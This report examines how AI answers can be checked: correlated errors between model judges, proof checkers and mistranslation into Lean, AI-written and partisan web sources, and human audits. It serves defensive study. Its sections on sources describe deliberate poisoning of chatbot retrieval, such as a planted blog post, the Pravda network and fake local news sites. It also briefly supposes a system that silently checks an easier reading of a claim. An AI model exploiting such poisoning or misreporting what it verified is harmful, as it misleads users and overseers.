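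Two models' errors can be related even when their overlap is low. Overlap usually means the number of errors both models make divided by the number of distinct errors they make in total. If two models make equally many errors, an overlap of 16% means that each repeats about 28% of the other's errors, and 21% means about 34%. These models were wrong on roughly 5% to 15% of the criteria, so unrelated errors would coincide much less often. Still, a second checker that shares a third of the first one's errors is much better than one that shares nearly all of them.

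Asking the same model again was less useful. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit of repeated votes came from the first three to five. Repetition averages out random errors, but it can't remove an error the model makes every time.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found much more overlap in errors. It compared language models with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted verdict but write no text. When one decision model was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50% that would be expected if the errors were unrelated. For the other, the figures were 87% and 48%. More expensive language models repeated these errors too.

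The difference is probably due partly to which errors the researchers counted. Peng and colleagues looked at all errors and removed ambiguous criteria, while Rao and Callison-Burch looked at confident errors, many of them on graded scales for essays and conversations. The models gave lower ratings than people did on most of those scales, so some apparent errors may reflect rating conventions that the models weren't given. But confident errors matter most when a system consults a second model only if the first has low confidence, because those errors never reach the second model.

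Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. The reviews covered 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Opus found 56 errors in a new session and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Opus also found.

| Reviewers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
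| Opus 4.6 twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

If the two models' findings had been unrelated, the mixed pair would have found about 96 errors, so the models still tended to miss some of the same errors. The gain may also come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from the models being different. On the 29 pieces that allowed the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

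The data have other problems. Song excluded 14 failed calls and one run of self-reviews whose records may not have been genuine model output, though the run wasn't part of the main comparison. The result in the table was among the best for a mixed pair, and other combinations found as few as 45% of the errors. A program matched the reviews to Korean descriptions of the errors, but two-thirds of Opus's reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some of the errors Opus found.

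A different model also has to be good at catching errors. The lightweight model Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than a same-model review. The formula shows why this can happen. A checker that shares 20% of the errors and catches 40% of the rest leaves an error rate of 6.8% after one check, while a checker that shares half and catches 80% of the rest leaves 6%. A new model can also add false alarms. In Song's experiment, some reviewers wrongly reported that features or tools didn't exist, perhaps because their training data didn't mention them.

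### Tools whose verdict doesn't come from a model

Some checks avoid most of the errors that models share because a program with fixed rules produces the result. If run repeatedly, the function randomNum would soon return a 10 or an 11, whatever Gemma wrote about its range. A calculator would get the same percentage from the council's figures even if every language model had learned a different one. A lookup in a bibliographic index or an official register shows whether a paper or a legal order is on record. Link-checking tools work so well against dead links for the same reason.

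Each tool answers a narrow question. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish the author's claim, the "artefact" that a tool actually checks, and the tool's verdict. An artefact might be a formal theorem, a script or a simulation. A good tool can connect the artefact to the verdict, but it can't show that the artefact matches the claim. The first, third and fourth rows here draw on their framework, and the others apply the same distinction:

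| Tool | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the author's claim |
| Running code | The program gives this output for this input | Whether it does what the user wanted |
| Statistics package | The result is right for this data and this test | Whether they are the right data and test |
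| Simulation | The equations have this approximate solution | Whether they describe the real case |
| Registry lookup | A matching record exists | Whether the record supports the claim |

Eigner and colleagues point out that even independently developed programs sometimes have related faults, so they recommend combining tools that work in different ways, such as a proof checker and a numerical package.

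### How the model gets back into the check

In most automated systems, a language model turns the claim into something the tool can check. If the model misreads the claim, the tool will check the wrong thing. For claim 7, a model might turn "average speeds fell by 8 mph" into a search for pages that contain that figure. The search would find many, but a calculation from speed surveys taken before and after the change would not confirm the claim.

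Code has the same weakness. A model can write both a program and its tests, and the program can pass without doing what the user asked. Eigner and colleagues cite work in which a substantial share of the programs that had passed a standard benchmark failed after researchers made its tests more thorough.

Their example is a claim that the largest value of f(x) = xe^(−x), for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The slope is (1 − x)e^(−x), which is zero at x = 1, so the maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The claim is therefore false if 0.37 is meant as an exact value, but true if it is rounded to two decimal places. The system ran both readings, and Lean, a widely used proof checker, refuted the exact one and proved the rounded one. Only the author can decide which was intended. A system that chose the easier reading without mentioning the problem would have reported only a proof.

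Mistranslation matters more as AI systems produce more mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated manuscripts, and about 42% of their main results had Lean versions. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain why a valid Lean proof doesn't always mean the written proof is correct. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors. Lean rightly accepted the resulting proof, but the written one was still wrong.

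They found smaller mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One step in the written paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, which makes it a weaker result. These mismatches don't cast doubt on the breakdown, because Lean's check establishes the theorem itself. But a mathematician who wants to reuse that step from the paper has to check it separately.

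Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, so no translator can be faithful in every case. People can still compare a particular formal statement with the claim it is meant to express, which usually takes much less work than checking the whole proof. That comparison is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

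Using other models to check the translation brings back the problem of shared errors. According to Eigner and colleagues, Bastounis and colleagues report that a project to translate 26 textbooks into Lean relied mainly on AI systems to check the meaning and produced many incorrect statements.

Eigner and colleagues propose several precautions. The system fixes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that a model can't replace a hard claim with an easier one. It writes a fresh version of each claim for every tool and translates each version back into ordinary language for comparison. A later audit changes one condition at a time and reruns the check. If the claim depends on that condition but the check still passes, the check never used the condition. People decide what ambiguous claims mean and how to handle mismatches.

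These precautions seem sensible, but there is little evidence for them. The team ran the tools on only two short claims and didn't run the audit. In their system, the same model also writes the version of a claim that each tool checks, so it can make the same misreading every time. Suppose 10% of the original claims are false, and the model misreads a tenth of those in a way that lets them pass. Even if the tool catches all the others, 1% of the original claims will be false and still pass. Adding more tools won't help if the model repeats its misreading.

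The traffic figure shows the same limit. A calculator can work out the change in collisions per mile driven, but only if a person or a model tells it to divide by traffic and someone has measured that traffic.

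## Checking answers against unreliable or AI-written sources

A checker that shares none of a model's errors can still go wrong if the documents it consults are false. For this reason, many automatic checks would accept claim 7 of the 20 mph answer, that average speeds fell by 8 mph.

### How a false claim becomes its own evidence

The figure could have reached the resident like this:

1. An AI system writes an article about the speed limit and makes up the fall of 8 mph.
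2. A website publishes the article without checking it.
3. Other sites copy or reword it, and search engines index the copies.
4. The resident's assistant retrieves some of these pages and repeats the figure with a link.
5. A fact-checking program searches for the figure, finds the same pages and returns "supported".

Nobody in this chain has to lie. If somebody publishes the assistant's answer, the next search may turn up one more page that agrees.

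A false page can quickly affect AI answers. Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* describes a stunt in which a journalist wrote a single blog post claiming to be a world-champion hot-dog eater. Google's AI search features were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

Twenty pages look like strong confirmation, but copies shouldn't count as separate witnesses. Suppose a page with the 8 mph figure is four times as likely to appear if the figure is true as if it is false. For n independent pages,

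odds after = odds before × 4ⁿ

Starting from even odds, one page raises the probability that the figure is true to 80%, and twenty independent pages raise the odds to about a trillion to one. But if nineteen authors copied the first page without checking it, their pages would have appeared whether or not the figure was true. Each copy therefore multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 4, and the probability stays at 80%. Even 80% is too high here, because an AI system with no speed survey to draw on is hardly more likely to write "8 mph" when that figure is right than when it is wrong.

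Search results can fill up with such copies without any visible loss of quality. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions with ten web pages each and had a small model combine each question's pages into 20 more articles. The AI articles then made up two-thirds of the documents but about 80% of the top ten results. Answers based on these results stayed about as accurate, at 68% to 70%, because the AI articles mostly repeated the original pages and were more often right. But if a fact-checker saw eight of these articles agree, all eight would have been rewrites of the same ten pages.

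When the team instead used articles with deliberately false names and numbers, a language model that ranked the results kept nearly all of them out of the top ten. With a keyword ranker, the false articles filled 19% of the top ten, but the answers hardly ever cited them. This is encouraging, but the original pages were still available to contradict the false ones. The resident's assistant may find no page that contradicts the 8 mph figure.

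### How much of the web AI has written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. This is the best current estimate, based on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

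Programs that detect AI text make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag isn't the share with AI text. The basic correction is

share with AI text = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

where f is the share of human-written pages that the detector wrongly flags and c is the share of AI pages that it catches. Suppose a detector flags 22% of pages, with f at 3% and c at 80%. The corrected share is 0.19/0.77, or about 25%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version with two detectors. They estimated false alarms with the help of pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text, and missed cases from test texts of known origin. They also let the error rates vary, for instance between English and other languages.

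The share differs a lot between kinds of page:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites, such as Wikimedia | 11.6% |
| Least central sites, such as small businesses and local organisations | 27.5% |

A site is "central" here if many well-linked sites link to it. Small local sites cover subjects like a town's speed limit, so the resident's search may return more AI text than a search about a national law would.

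These figures cover all pages in a snapshot, old and new. Visokay and colleagues report that the firm Graphite found that the AI share of newly published English-language articles rose sharply at first, then stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Both findings can be right, because new pages only gradually outnumber older human-written ones. Neither finding measures accuracy, and the 24% includes pages that a person wrote and a model only revised.

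AI assistants sometimes cite AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through a detector. It classed about 16% as AI-written. The share was highest for Copilot (28%) and lowest for ChatGPT (7%). The true share may be higher, because the detector missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written and flagged none of 200 human-written texts.

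Factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool", is one of the sites with the most AI-written pages in this sample. An assistant that cites it may be supporting its answer with another AI system's research.

### AI-written encyclopedias and invented references

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 entries. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), the language model Grok writes and revises the articles and assembles their citations, while readers can only suggest corrections. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times when the Guardian tested it with just over a dozen questions, but not on widely scrutinised topics such as the HIV/AIDS epidemic. This would make sense if assistants use Grokipedia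 when they find few other sources, but readers then also have few other sources to check it against.

Google's and Microsoft's AI tools and Perplexity have also cited Grokipedia, though it was still a minor source overall, according to a Verge report quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*.

*What did Elon change?* (2025), an analysis by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, found that a lower share of Grokipedia's sources are reliable than of English Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cites the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times. These are a tiny fraction of its citations, but English Wikipedia cites neither site. Some of the analysis's reliability categories come from Wikipedia's editors, so a defender of Grokipedia could object to the use of a rival's standard.

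Invented references can become evidence in a similar way. Fifty of the biomedical passages that Topaz and colleagues used to test models had already appeared in print with an invented reference. Someone who searches for one of those invented titles may find a real paper that cites it and copy the reference. Anyone checking a reference should therefore look for the cited work itself or its publisher's record, and ignore mentions in other papers' reference lists.

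### Sites that target chatbots and voters

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that a Moscow-based network called Pravda spreads false claims across the web, mainly to influence chatbots' answers rather than to persuade people directly. The finding came from NewsGuard, whose ratings of news outlets Loru and colleagues used as their standard. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard links the increase to the adoption of live web search.

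In September 2026, Politico published an audit by NewsGuard analysts of chatbots' answers about US elections. The analysts gave seven chatbots prompts involving twelve partisan sites that look like local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, but only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source mentioned in the text was a partisan site.

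The rates ranged from 29% for Grok to 71% for ChatGPT. With 24 answers per chatbot, one answer moves a rate by about four points, so small differences between chatbots are not meaningful. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, perhaps because the left-leaning networks published much more often during that period. The prompts were tied to these twelve sites, so 48.2% is a poor estimate of the rate for election questions in general.

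The audit counted citations and didn't test whether the cited articles were false, though a partisan site can also mislead by omission.

*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR, the US public radio network, asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site with 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat, and NPR couldn't find out who runs them.

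ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 of NPR's test responses, or about half, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Huo notes that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a company can evidently limit this problem when it selects search results.

### Testing chatbots on known falsehoods

Chatbots did fairly well when NPR and NewsGuard tested them on foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. For each, the team wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026, they asked six chatbots with web access and four search engines all 30 questions. An answer counted as a debunking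 only if it opened with a correction, analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion.

On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, and they left falsehoods entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results debunked a majority of the narratives, although Google's mostly succeeded and Bing's mostly failed. These summaries left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did.

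The scoring was lenient towards search engines. A page of results failed only if every relevant link uncritically repeated the falsehood, so one good link let a page pass, whether or not a user would have opened it. That makes the chatbots' better result more impressive. But NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 narratives, and a chatbot may have more trouble with a falsehood that nobody has examined. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" responses provided useful context and links.

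The British charity Full Fact (2026) asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about false claims, many of them involving fake or mislabelled images, before and after publishing its own fact-checks. It lists many mistakes from before publication but only six from afterwards, five of which repeated earlier ones. For instance, Grok still described an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real.

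Published checks therefore probably help, though other outlets may have covered the same claims in the meantime. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher quoted by NPR, has found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. Wack has also found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as they were in the search results for the 8 mph figure.

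Outdated sources are a more ordinary problem. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the core misinformation behind the most sensitive of the 22 questions analysed, but some presented old policies or figures as current.

### Ratings, trusted lists, archives and tracing

NewsGuard counts citations of unreliable sources and also sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. It therefore has a financial interest in finding bad sources, although other researchers could repeat its count.

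Ratings can warn readers about a known partisan site, but a new site has no rating until somebody examines it. The Alaska Independent, a partisan site covering a Senate race, registered its web address five months before the November 2026 election. Ratings also apply to whole sites, so if a good local newspaper had copied the 8 mph figure, its high rating would have made the error more believable.

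A stricter option is to let the checker use only trusted sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models checking claims from memory reached a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Reasoning added 0.06, and curated evidence helped more than reasoning or open web search. But a curated collection can't help with claims it doesn't cover, and professional fact-checkers are unlikely to have looked into one town's traffic speeds. The council would presumably be on any list of trusted sources, but it has a reason not to mention that traffic fell.

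Archives from before 2022 contain very little AI text, but they can't be used to check a limit that began in April 2024. For recent subjects, dated copies are more useful for working out who copied whom, since a page saved in June can't have been copied from one that first appeared in July. The earliest saved copy may not be the original, though, because archives miss many pages.

Tracing copies to their first appearance is the only one of these measures aimed directly at claim 7. A fact-checker could compare the twenty pages' dates, links and wording to trace them to one article, then look for a speed survey behind it. If there is none, the figure is unsupported, but showing that it is false would require speed data.

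Assistants can make this harder. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* criticises chatbots for citing syndicated or AI-summarised copies of articles instead of the originals. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video impersonating Le Point. Looking for the story in the magazine itself would have exposed the fake, no matter how many sites repeated it.

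But models can also do some of the tracing. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data.

### Who sets the ratings

Someone has to decide which sources are reliable, and people disagree about who should. NPR identified state-aligned media by combining databases from think tanks, private companies and the French government, while Wikipedia's editors keep their own lists. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes how Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger and other conservatives want Wikipedia to abolish what Sanger calls "source blacklists". They argue that editors accept CNN but avoid The Federalist because of partisan bias. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) says that Americans on the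 left and right increasingly differ over basic facts, so no chatbot can give political answers that everyone accepts as neutral.

If the company behind an assistant picks the sources and keeps the list secret, Kelly's worry about models supplying their own standard applies to the company instead. If the company published the list with its reasons, outsiders could at least dispute it.

Facts about a publisher are easier to agree on than a reliability score. Almost all the answers in the election audit lacked a plain statement of the site's political ties. The local Juneau Independent had already reported who was behind two of the Alaskan sites: American Independent Media for The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation for The Alaska Navigator. A chatbot could pass on such facts without rating the publisher. It could also have told voters that the Kalamazoo Beacon's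 owner was unknown and that every story on the site was about the same candidate.

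## Human audits: samples, missed errors and cost

Human audits of AI answers are useful because a reviewer who knows a town, for example, may notice that an answer about it leaves out a traffic figure. But people also miss errors, and their time is expensive.

### Reviewing every answer or a sample

People can audit AI answers by reviewing each one before anyone uses it, to fix its errors, or by reviewing a sample, to estimate how often the system is wrong. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI tool to draft 7,545 clinic notes and rated 356 of them for errors. Ratings like these can help a hospital decide whether to keep the tool, but they don't find or fix errors in the other 7,189 notes.

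A sample gives a reliable estimate of the error rate only if it resembles the rest of the answers. The rate would look too high if physicians mostly rated notes that had annoyed them, and too low if they mostly rated notes on quiet days with simple cases. The usual solution is to pick the answers at random.

### The EBU and BBC audit

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a large sampling audit, led by the BBC, of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. The organisers chose 30 questions based on real audience searches, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?", and some broadcasters added their own. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put each question to the free version of each assistant in a new chat. Each broadcaster asked the assistants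 to use its reporting where possible, and those that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks.

Then 271 journalists rated about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. For each, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. These are the results for the 2,709 answers to the shared questions:

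| Significant issue | All answers | Lowest broadcaster | Highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4% | 24% |

The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems, the most common kind, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for each of the other assistants.

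The ratings for context show that a knowledgeable auditor can notice when an answer omits important information. In an answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the cited source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. ChatGPT's omission made the share of analysed events that climate change had intensified appear to be 11% instead of 86%.

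The EBU used briefings, videos and worked examples to make the ratings consistent, but its methodology gives no figure for how often two journalists would rate the same answer alike. The differences between broadcasters are too large to be due to chance. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers to the shared questions, so if the true rate were 45% everywhere, nearly all broadcasters should have found rates between about 35% and 55%. Some of the spread may come from real differences between languages, and some from stricter or more lenient journalists, as the EBU acknowledges.

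Project teams also checked every significant issue that a journalist had flagged. This removes false alarms but does little to catch errors that nobody flagged, so the 45% figure could be too low.

The EBU audit is also out of date. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the audit and had moved to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published the results. Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash, and Google has since released newer models. Among the answers the BBC evaluated, the share with significant issues had already fallen from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the audit, mentions hopes of continuing the research on a rolling basis. A later round had probably not appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that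 protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If the true share of wrong answers is p, and the reviewers never miss one, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean sample at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound, which works out at

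upper bound ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So 300 clean answers are good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. They are no evidence that it is zero, and 30 clean answers leave room for an error rate of 10%.

Reviewers do miss errors, though. If they catch only a share r of the wrong answers, the bound becomes

upper bound ≈ 3/(nr)

If reviewers catch 60% of errors and find none in a random sample of 300 answers, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.7%. If reviewers can't catch any errors, finding none is no evidence of a low error rate, however large the sample.

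The bound also assumes that errors are unrelated. In the EBU audit, the share of answers with a significant issue other than sourcing ranged from 9% for a question about the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one about Trump's trade war. An auditor would learn very little about the reliability of answers on trade wars from a thousand clean answers to the World Cup question, so a wider range of questions is more useful than more answers to the same ones.

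### Planting errors to measure reviewers

An auditor can estimate r, the share of errors that reviewers find, by planting known mistakes (seeded errors) in the material and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, r is about 0.6. If they also find 30 real errors, there were probably about 30/0.6 = 50 in total, with about 20 still undetected.

Twenty seeded errors give only a rough estimate of r. Finding 12 of them is consistent with a true r from about 0.36 to 0.81, and at the lower end, 300 clean answers rule out only error rates above 2.8%. If the auditor finds 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 0.50 to 0.70. The auditor should also keep a list of the planted errors to remove them all afterwards.

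The estimate depends on which errors the auditor plants. The best evidence comes from tests of AI reviewers, but the problem is the same for people. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most systems caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into papers, and human raters judged that 34% of a sample of these contradictions didn't fit the surrounding sentences. A reviewer might notice the poor fit without understanding the error.

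Omissions are especially hard to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed had all been made by deleting information. An auditor who plants only wrong numbers in answers like the one about the speed limit will not learn whether reviewers would notice the missing traffic figure.

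### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they have both missed without planting any. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, which suggests that the first finds about two-thirds of all errors. If those 20 errors are two-thirds of the total, there are 30:

total ≈ (20 × 15)/10 = 30

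Together they have found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

Two reviewers can estimate the total number of errors by multiplying the number each found and dividing by the number both found. This works only if the errors one reviewer finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other 15, but both use the same AI assistant, which points them to the same mistakes, so they have 14 errors in common. The estimate is (20 × 15)/14, or about 21. They have also found 21 different errors between them, so the audit looks complete. If there are really 30, the reviewers have missed nine.

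Reviewers who work separately can also find too many of the same errors, because some errors are easy for everyone to spot. Applied to the errors that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found in Song's experiment, the formula estimates a total of 102, but Song had planted 150. Treating the estimate as a minimum is therefore safer, unless the reviewers have different specialities. A statistician and a traffic engineer might find few of the same errors, which would make the estimate too high.

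### How many AI errors professionals catch

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) directly measured how well people detect errors in AI scores. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores, some of which the team had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The team had told them to verify the scores because the system could be wrong.

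The teachers rejected 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. If auditors caught only 44% of errors (r = 0.44), finding none in 300 answers would put the upper bound on the error rate at 2.3%. Scoring a video is partly subjective, so the 44% figure may not apply to checking factual claims.

Other experiments measure the harm that wrong advice does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians with 20 hours of training in using and evaluating AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference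 of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those fell by about 28 points.

This tendency to go along with automated output and disregard evidence against it is usually called automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker when experts did the kind of task they do at work, and many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to take care. The trial in Pakistan suggests that expertise and training don't remove the bias, though it used written cases, which are not quite a physician's normal work.

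Human review can work very well in the right conditions. *For the record*, a literature review on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that clinicians who dictated a note know what it should contain without relying on the software's version. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

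### Seeing the AI's answer first

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

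People seem to resist wrong AI advice better when they have already committed to an answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before seeing an AI estimate. Wrong advice then moved 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. This figure can't be compared directly with the fall among radiologists, because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. The advice also helped little, moving only 29 assessments from the wrong side to the right side.

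A fair test would give people the same task in both orders, judging before and after they see the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises such a trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians diagnosed patients better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own. It is therefore plausible that reviewers should judge first, but those who see the AI's answer first won't necessarily do worse than reviewers without AI.

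### Time pressure and rare errors

In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice persuaded people, but it made the estimates they then gave less accurate. Outside an experiment, a rushed reviewer can also skip the check. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking AI output less when rushed or when little seemed to be at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

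Rare errors are a more serious problem for audits. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a long line of research showing that people who monitor for rare signals, such as faults on a display, detect a smaller share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. In the experiments with physicians and radiologists, the advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of the test cases. By contrast, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites AI-written clinical summaries with hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reviewer would read about 68 of these summaries for each one with a hallucination.

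Detection rates from the experiments are therefore probably too high for systems that seldom err. Seeded errors can cause the same problem. If an auditor plants 20 errors in 40 answers, reviewers will soon expect errors often, and r will be higher than in ordinary work. Spreading the 20 errors over a thousand answers would give a more accurate figure but cost much more.

### People and AI reviewing together

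People and AI systems often miss different errors. One video in the experiment by Dong and colleagues placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI system flagged this error, which all 12 teachers had missed.

People working with AI usually do better than people working alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court filings met the requirements for a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. They were 6% more accurate and took over 25% less time when they had an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages.

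There is less evidence that joint review beats AI alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI by itself. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food aid programme, and gives a reason to expect joint review to help in some audits. Even when the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, AI-only review met the target for payment errors in 21 jurisdictions, compared with 27 when ordinary reviewers also looked at cases the AI hadn't flagged. This advantage follows largely from the simulation's assumption that there are some errors the AI cannot detect, but the assumption is reasonable. Auditors can copy the design by always including some unflagged answers in their sample.

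Warnings from other models may also help people resist bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but the traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show which advice to doubt.

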